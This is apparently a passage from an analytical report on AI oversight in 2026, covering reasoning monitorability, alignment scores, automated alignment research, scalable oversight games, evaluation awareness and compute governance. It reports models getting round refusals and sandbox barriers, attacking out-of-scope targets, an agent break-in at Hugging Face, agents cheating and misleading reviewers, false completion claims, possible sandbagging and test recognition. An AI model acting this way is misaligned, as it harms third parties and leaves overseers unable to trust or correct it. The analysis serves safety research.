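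Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five linked steps when some of them need fairly obscure facts, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra often got questions wrong that he thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. So the half-hour horizon in mathematics doesn't mean Astra can silently do anything that would take a person half an hour.

Understanding AI also quotes an independent test, whose author it doesn't name, which found that Astra has "8.6x better odds" of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought than the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable 5.1 succeeded 20 percent of the time, Astra would succeed about 68 percent of the time, which is 3.4 times as often, not 8.6. AISI's two horizons also happen to differ by a factor of 8.6, but they compare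 Astra with Sol and are measured in minutes.

### The better alignment scores

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it judged the model more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the company's most aligned model. The system card reports these comparisons, the first three at the highest reasoning setting:

| What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
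|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or barrier in its working environment | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted server outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The coding result is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' chains of thought. A model that wrote less could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The first four comparisons depend mainly on what the models did, so lower monitorability can't easily explain their results. However, Astra recognises tests more often than Sol, which might explain them.

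The scores don't show that Astra can be trusted to stay within bounds in every setting, and OpenAI doesn't claim that they do. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra acted maliciously against targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to get harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500 runs.

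Better alignment gives monitors less to catch. But OpenAI also uses monitoring to check whether a model's good behaviour in tests carries over to untested situations, so the alignment scores can't fully make up for weaker monitoring.

### Architecture or intelligence?

OpenAI says Astra's greater control over its reasoning is not due to its architecture. It is also fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. Tomek Korbak, who was then investigating the problem at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to "a jump in intelligence". He reported that controllability rose during Astra's RL training, and that across several generations of models it correlated closely with the ability to reason without writing.

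Korbak had no obvious wish to excuse looping. He wrote that the day a frontier developer trained a frontier-scale recurrent model would be one of the darkest of the AI era, and that it had not yet come. (He was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October.)

Pachocki was more specific, writing that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This depth is the longest chain of calculations in which each one depends on the one before. He wanted to prevent what he called "a race into unmonitorability" among competitors who wrongly believed that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning. He added that monitorability was getting worse, but for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

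Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was more worried. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes his remark that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". When the first report about its architecture appeared, Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He thought the looping was probably limited and that Astra still relied on written reasoning, though less. He most feared that OpenAI would keep scaling up the technique until models did almost all their reasoning in their internal numbers. He had just spent days investigating the Hugging Face attack and thought the inquiry would have gone far less well without the agents' chains of thought. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, likewise thought that once OpenAI had the technique, it could increase the recurrence enormously and destroy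 monitorability.

Pachocki's figure describes present models, so it doesn't resolve that fear. It limits how much looping can have contributed to Astra's results, but less tightly than it first appears to, because the relevant comparison is with Sol and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, a model from 2023. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice as much, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Outsiders don't know the depth of any of the three models.

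The controllability scores are the best evidence for OpenAI's explanation, because they had risen steeply before Astra. The odds that a model followed an instruction about its reasoning rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol, and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. If Astra was the first of these models to use looping, as Understanding AI reports, looping can't explain the earlier, larger rise. A model's architecture also normally stays the same throughout RL, so architecture alone can't explain a score that rises during RL. It might still contribute, since a model with spare depth could learn to use it during RL.

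The ability to reason without writing is harder to attribute to intelligence alone. Subramani says this ability had been doubling about once a year. At that pace, the increase AISI measured between Sol and Astra would have taken about three years, but OpenAI released the two models months apart. He also objects that "more intelligent" barely explains the increase, because something specific must let the model take more silent steps, and looping is an obvious candidate. Another candidate is better pretraining, which by OpenAI's measure improved unusually fast in 2026. The mathematics problems may also have leaked into Astra's training data, although that wouldn't explain Subramani's results.

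OpenAI's November 2026 study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so the company can't be claiming that architecture never matters. The Ouro experiments suggest a limited effect. Doubling the number of loops made the models' reasoning less revealing on three of eight tasks, mainly when the prompt told them to conceal something. But those models are so small that they may have had little ability for extra depth to amplify.

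Changes in training and general capability probably explain most of the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning, while looping may well explain a good part of what Astra can now do without writing out its reasoning. Only OpenAI can test this at anything close to Astra's scale. It could train two models on the same data with the same compute, one looped and one not, and compare them after identical RL.

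The answer affects what developers can do about it. They could recover whatever was lost to looping by using fewer loops, and an outside auditor could check how many a model uses. If the rest of the loss comes from greater intelligence, a developer that never used looping would run into the same problem a little later. Because looping gets more out of a given amount of memory, every firm has a reason to try one more loop in its next model.

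## AI whose work people can still check

An overseer can check a model's result without following how the model reached it, as long as the work isn't beyond them. Experts can do this with much of what today's models produce. These models are also capable enough to show failures worth studying. In July, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, and researchers could learn from them why agents would do that. They couldn't have learned this from GPT-3, which could never have taken part in such an attack. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

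Models this capable can also do some alignment research, and Leike's plan depends on using them for it while people can still judge the results.

### The sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops in *AI for AI safety* (2025). In one, AI systems help make AI more capable, and the more capable systems help even more. In the other, people use AI they can trust to get better at aligning AI, judging its risks and restraining its development, which lets them use more capable AI safely. If AI speeds up the first loop while safety still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, Carlsmith expects the researchers to run out of time.

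He thinks the second loop might work best in a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot take power from humanity, given the precautions people have taken. This would be a good stage at which to use any extra time a slowdown provides. It would also be frightening, because AI would be close to being able to take power and could probably drive rapid AI progress if developers used it for that.

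This definition covers what AI could do to people, not whether people can judge its work. An AI on a securely isolated server might write papers that no expert can evaluate. A plan to have AI do alignment research needs AI that people can both contain and check.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also from 2025, Carlsmith considers Leike's goal of building an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that anyone who could align a superintelligence without AI help could also build this less capable system, and would then align the superintelligence much faster. Building it first might even be the only way people can succeed. The argument shows that building this system is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that people can do either.

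Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, think the plan to use AI for alignment research has its steps in the wrong order, because people must align an AI before they can safely rely on its help. The order is defensible when people can check the AI's work. A developer can then use research from an AI it doesn't fully trust, because its own experts can tell when the research is bad.

Checking an AI's work gets less reliable as the AI improves, even if the work looks the same. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent anything so good. The same story would be very weak evidence if it came from a superintelligence. Experts who review a model's research also rely on a sense of what would be hard to fake, and that sense comes from dealing with people.

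Some kinds of research are easier to check than others. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research where progress means raising a number, such as a score for honesty, or where experiments can settle a dispute, as in biology. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, where people can only think hard about whether an argument is right. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work.

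All this assumes that the AI is trying to do the work well. An AI could instead sabotage the research or do less than it can, and OpenAI has already concluded that it probably couldn't catch Astra secretly underperforming.

### Research that is convincing but wrong

For most of this period, AI might be too weak to help with safety research. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AI will already be able to take over by the time it can transform safety research, or that the time between the two will be too short for developers to benefit. But he expects that any AI capable of taking over could also do expert alignment research, since it would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So somebody will probably have an AI that can do this research before people lose control, but perhaps only for a few weeks.

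A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that AI's help with alignment may come late because alignment research is judged by people, who may be wrong, while capability research can ultimately be measured objectively, for example by revenue from AI. If this makes capability research inherently easier to automate, working harder on automated alignment won't remove alignment's disadvantage.

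AI could also produce a lot of research that is convincing but wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could happen even if the AI has no hidden aims. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next one isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. The developer deploys the next model if the estimate is high enough.

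That estimate requires judgements that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to get wrong. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and decide how much these reveal. They then have to combine many findings that may share the same flaws.

Suppose five studies all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.03 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance that all five rest on the same false assumption, the chance that all are wrong rises to at least 5 percent, more than 150 times as high. Concluding from the five studies that the model is safe would then be reckless, even if every study's own uncertainty estimate were correct.

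Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of the same model tend to share blind spots, and together they can write more than anyone can compare. Some of their mistakes wouldn't occur to a person. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later experiments usually expose errors in physics, but a developer might discover an error in alignment research only after deploying a dangerous model.

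This is a strong objection to letting AI make the final judgement on its successor. It is weaker while people choose the research directions and weigh the evidence, which is how Bowkis and colleagues describe the early stage of automation. Even then, an AI that runs routine tests decides many details, such as which behaviours to look for.

Many of the errors AI makes today are reportedly still fairly easy to catch, though they are common. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary of a METR report, counts deceptive behaviour in about 25 of 44 misalignment incidents. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled users even on closer review. The count can't include deceptions that nobody detected.

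### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let weaker overseers, including weaker AI systems, supervise stronger AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how such methods hold up as the gap widens. They had language models play games in which one player, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. From the results of each pairing, they gave every model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If G is the Guard's rating and H the Houdini's, then

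P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. They propose that skill at a game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once there is nothing left to learn. A simple counting game followed this pattern. They then fitted the lines for four games that resemble oversight more closely.

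| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's chance at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one secret killer | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Attackers gain more than auditors | 10.0% |
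| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | The Guard improves, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

A gap of 400 points in general ability is large enough that voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. Debate seems to work far better than the other games at this gap, but a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin. The trend is more encouraging than the score, because judges got better with general ability while debaters did not get better at misleading them. On one of the four sets of debate questions, though, greater ability made little difference to either side.

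The percentages assume the best possible chain of overseers. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Suppose the last model is 500 points above the first overseer, each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles, and the game favours the Guard by 200 points when the players are equally able. If the first overseer checks the last model directly, it is 300 points behind and has a 15 percent chance of success. With two steps of 250 points, each Guard is only 50 points behind and has a 43 percent chance, but both must succeed, so the overall chance is 18 percent. With three equal steps, the overall chance falls to 16 percent.

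These numbers are better for comparing games than for forecasting. The Houdinis deceived because their prompts told them to, the models date from early 2025 or before, and Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains of overseers from the results of single games. In Backdoor Code, the stronger attackers did better because they wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

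Overseers would also have less time if new models arrived faster, even if oversight became no less reliable. Engels and colleagues derive a half-life for human control, assuming that each round of nested oversight has a fixed chance of failing permanently. At a 10 percent risk per round, the half-life is 6.6 years with one round a year and 2.2 years with three.

Bowkis and colleagues later raised a more basic problem with debate and with methods that break a hard judgement into easier parts. Neither has a good way to combine evidence that shares the same flaws, and much of assessing an AI's safety involves combining such evidence.

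### What automated researchers have managed

AI has since begun to do oversight research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work as a test of whether models can help align themselves. The usual score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with ideal supervision. An unofficial summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, says that people reached 0.23 in seven days and that nine agents reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000.

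In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After another copy of Claude approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

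The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model starts at 0.4 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, a method that raises it to 0.7 scores 50 percent. Chen and colleagues combined scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the result when scores are uneven. Scores of 90 and 10 percent combine to 30 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50. The best methods' scores ranged from 26 percent on sycophancy to 96 percent on reward hacking, with 82 percent on deception. In all ten cases, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

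For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, since the people never saw a score and couldn't improve their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while people closed 20 percent. The paper's chart of these results compares the agents' best ideas with the average human idea, which makes the difference look larger.

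One small experiment comes much closer to Carlsmith's second loop. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65 percent of the measured safety gap with only about 2,400 examples. The version that Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

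The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues found the cheating with a monitor that read the agents' reasoning, and Opus 4.8 confirmed each case. The agents also ran on Opus 4.8, so it could have shared their blind spots, and the 2.4 percent is therefore a minimum.

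Agents have done much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

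The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas much like the original authors', then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They left more than half of their model credit unspent, and their papers exceeded the length limit. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went similarly.

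Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. That bias can't explain much, because the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

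Developers describe more success inside their own companies. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks, though this isn't in the 81-page system card. The claim is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' results, since an agent that can do the engineering can save a lot of time without having good research ideas.

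People can also become unable to check AI's work because there is too much of it, well before any single piece is too difficult. METR's use of AI analysts in the Hugging Face inquiry is an early example, as people were sometimes slow to notice the analysts' mistakes.

So in mid-2026, AI was already useful for alignment problems with a measurable goal, where people could check its results fairly well. Experts could still judge its open-ended research, but that research was of little use to them. Both experiments mostly used Opus 4.8, and newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

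### Models that recognise a test

People can learn from a near-human model only if it behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, makes that less likely. In a test of whether it would flatter a user's political views, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "I think you're testing me" and asked the testers to be honest about what they were doing (Fortune, *‘I think you’re testing me’*, 2025).

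By early 2026, this was limiting what outside testers could conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no serious misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6, but the model often wrote that it was in a test. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo left open that more work would help, so gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* goes too far in concluding that Apollo was effectively unable to do its job. But that work takes time, and a developer about to release a model may not want to wait.

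A little arithmetic shows how badly this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *m* of real situations, recognises a fraction *a* of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The testers will then observe

observed rate = *m* × (1 − *a*)

According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, Apollo caught GPT-6 Astra falsifying data labels in 0.17 percent of runs of a simulated research task. If, to use an invented figure, Astra had recognised 90 percent of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, the true rate would be 1.7 percent. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because a model that thinks a hacking exercise isn't real may do things in it that it would refuse to do to an actual company. Testers therefore don't know whether to correct their figures up or down.

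OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment tests show about the model's behaviour outside them. This is one reason Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to interpret.

Testers also measure test awareness largely by reading what models write. Apollo knew that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested because the model wrote so. A model that writes less can recognise just as many tests but mention fewer of them, so the measured rate could fall even as the problem gets worse.

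Training can add to the problem, because an automated researcher told to raise a safety score could do so by finding data that teaches a model to spot safety tests. In an experiment with the early version of Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness. But that check also depends on someone being able to detect evaluation awareness.

Developers can instead monitor real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring for misalignment on all of Astra's tool use for outside customers. This provides better evidence about ordinary behaviour than any artificial test can, but it may reveal a problem only once the harm is under way. It also doesn't show how Astra would behave in situations customers haven't yet put it in, such as one where it had a real chance to escape human control.

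### One period or several?

Carlsmith treats capability as a single scale when he describes the sweet spot. A commenter named John called this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. Carlsmith notes that AI might be ready to help countries or firms coordinate before it is ready to do alignment research, so each use could have its own sweet spot.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems' abilities are uneven, so no single date marks the point at which they match or overtake people. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that beat human experts at optimising the training of small language models, but their own agents couldn't tell when a research question was settled. Astra can solve competition mathematics without writing out its working, but gets most KenKen puzzles wrong that way.

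Whether an AI outperforms people matters less for oversight than whether people can check its work. A superhuman AI mathematician could write its proofs in a formal language, and ordinary software could verify every step. A model that claims to have found a security hole in a program can demonstrate it. Checking that a program has no security holes is much harder, even if the model that wrote it is no better than a good human programmer. Advice about which research to fund may be impossible to check for years, even if it comes from a mediocre adviser.

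The order in which abilities arrive could decide whether there is a sweet spot for the hardest work. Carlsmith worries that AI will be able to automate capability research long before it can help much with safety. The July attack points to another bad order, in which hacking ability arrives well before research judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, but it failed as an independent researcher in the second run by Kirgis and colleagues. If that gap persists, AI that is good enough for conceptual alignment research may also be able to escape the precautions around it.

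Some of the work that depends on this lever is therefore more urgent than the rest. Behavioural tests are urgent because they lose value with each model that is better at spotting them. Handing open-ended research to AI has to wait until AI is better at it, but people can prepare for that now. Carlsmith lists a shortage of data among the reasons automation might fail, since alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Detailed reviews of failed AI papers, like the ones Kirgis and colleagues released, would supply some of that data, and they are easiest to get while experts can still explain exactly what is wrong.

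## Frontier training concentrated in a few firms

An agreement to keep models' reasoning readable, or to hold back new models until experts can check their work, needs the consent of everyone who could break it. In late 2026, that is still only a few firms, and a government can start identifying who is training frontier models by looking for the large data centers they use.

### Why hardware is easier to control than ideas

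AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control compute much more easily than the other two. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and while one person is using a chip's full power, nobody else can use it.

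Large training runs are also hard to hide. They need thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can cover several football fields and use a lot of power. GPT-4 was probably trained in a data centre with a capacity of more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. Whoever owns the chips can count them, knows how fast they run, and can disconnect them to cut off a customer.

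The supply chain for these chips is very narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Controls on AI chips would not affect most computing, because only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres.

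A government could require cloud companies to report large training runs, keep a register of AI chips, or deny chips to firms that break the rules. Sastry and colleagues also describe controls built into the chips. One would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of others, so that nobody could link enough chips for frontier training. Another would require several parties to approve a large run cryptographically before it started. Sastry and colleagues call these mechanisms highly speculative, since nobody has shown that they would work or withstand tampering.

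Some advocates of AI regulation want governments to regulate training as well as use because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A copy can run on a small number of chips, and thieves can steal it. Training is the last stage at which a dangerous model depends on a facility that outsiders can see.

But seeing a data centre doesn't reveal what it is computing. A million of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 19 hours, on the assumptions Sastry and colleagues use for cost estimates. An inspector who knew about all of these chips would still need the owner's records, or trustworthy monitoring on the chips, to find out what they had computed that day.

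### Who has the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, has estimated how much compute five leading developers use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Best estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
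| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years. A newcomer would have to match what these firms have now and what they add while it catches up.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a government could also reach them through their cloud providers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its records don't cover every owner, but ownership seems to have become more concentrated.

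Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed, so a regulator who dealt only with Nvidia would miss most of Google's compute. China may in time develop a separate supply chain. Sastry and colleagues point out that US export controls give it a strong reason to do so, though they expect this to be extremely difficult.

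There is also a lot of AI compute that the leading developers don't use. Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years, but for now a rich enough newcomer could probably rent what it needed. The price of frontier training and the skill it takes limit the number of leading developers more than any physical lack of chips does.

### A letter and an accord

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers used their position to ask the US government to support an international effort on automated AI development. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", called for building the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder pointed out that the signers wanted the means to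 slow development but were not yet asking for a slowdown.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the letter's text and a first-day count of signatures. The signers included 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the statement. xAI, which SpaceX had taken over, was the only leading developer conspicuously missing. Only 1,224 people were needed to represent most of the frontier, which would have been impossible if fifty firms had been training comparable models.

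The signers also explained that having a small number of firms isn't enough, because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they cooperated. With fewer players, a defection is easier to notice, but each player is still tempted to defect. Competition law can also make it risky for firms even to discuss a joint slowdown. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties.

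Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was too soft. He objected that "strengthen oversight" sounds reassuring but does little against a superintelligence that can improve itself. Mowshowitz partly agreed but thought fewer of the people who mattered would have signed a blunter text.

Two months later, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which means all five developers in Epoch AI's table and the biggest designer of AI chips. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection:

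- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable could use these meetings to press the others to do the same.

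However, the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets no common auditor or testing method, so each firm can choose who examines it and how. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the firms were already doing some of what the accord calls for or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard told AP that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

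None of the four layers limits how fast the firms may develop AI, and earlier the same day Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology. The firms that train the strongest models were able to agree within a few weeks on how to inspect themselves, but the accord did not provide the tools the July signers had asked for, and it did not include any Chinese developer.

### The frontier gets more expensive while each ability gets cheaper

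The compute needed to train a frontier model rises as developers compete to build stronger models, while the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, such as that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, falls as methods improve. Sastry and colleagues expected both trends to continue. A few firms could therefore remain the only ones training frontier models while many others learned to build what the leaders had built a few years earlier.

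If a capability needs *C* FLOP today and the same compute goes *g* times as far each year, then after *t* years it needs

*C* / *g*ᵗ

Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 costs about $5.60 an hour to rent and runs at 30 percent of its top speed. On those assumptions, training a model to reach a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would cost about $520 million. The table shows what reaching the same capability would take four years later if chip prices stayed the same.

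| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after four years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $50 million |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $6.5 million |
| 6-fold | 8 × 10²² FLOP | $400,000 |
| 9-fold | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP | $80,000 |

At the slowest rate, training the model would still take a well-funded company. A start-up could afford it at a threefold gain, and a university department could at a sixfold gain. Chips will probably also get cheaper, which would lower all four costs further.

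The true rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate is close to the central figure, at threefold a year, or about ninefold if improvements after pretraining are counted. A sixfold gain lies between their two estimates.

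These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The compute saved on predicting text may be a poor guide to the compute saved on building a coding agent. The gains also depend partly on compute. Sastry and colleagues note that it probably helps researchers find better algorithms by letting them try more ideas and see which ones work at scale.

By contrast, the compute used in frontier training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another four years at that pace would make the largest run 625 times as big, or about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and it would cost about $1.6 trillion at the prices above. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest cloud companies will invest a little over $1 trillion in everything they build in 2027. Cheaper chips would help, but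 growth in frontier training seems likely to slow, and the leaders' advantage in compute would then widen more slowly.

The spread of a fixed level of capability matters for some dangers more than others. People who mainly fear an AI more capable than any before it need to watch the few firms that could build one. Watching those firms also helps protect against criminals using the hacking skills of July's agents, but only until other developers can afford to train such an agent. A halt to frontier training would also turn today's frontier into a fixed capability, which more firms would reach each year the halt lasted.

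Both trends complicate regulatory thresholds set in FLOP. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 above it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise such thresholds or cope with a large number of models. But a higher threshold would exempt models as capable as those the law covers today, and even if the threshold stays where it is, better algorithms will let developers build equally capable models below it. Limits based on perplexity, which Pachocki favours, would follow capability more closely.

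### How others catch up

Open-weight models are the quickest way for a capability to spread, because whoever downloads one pays nothing for the training. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capability index. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had published that average by June, so it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, and the lag may have grown since.

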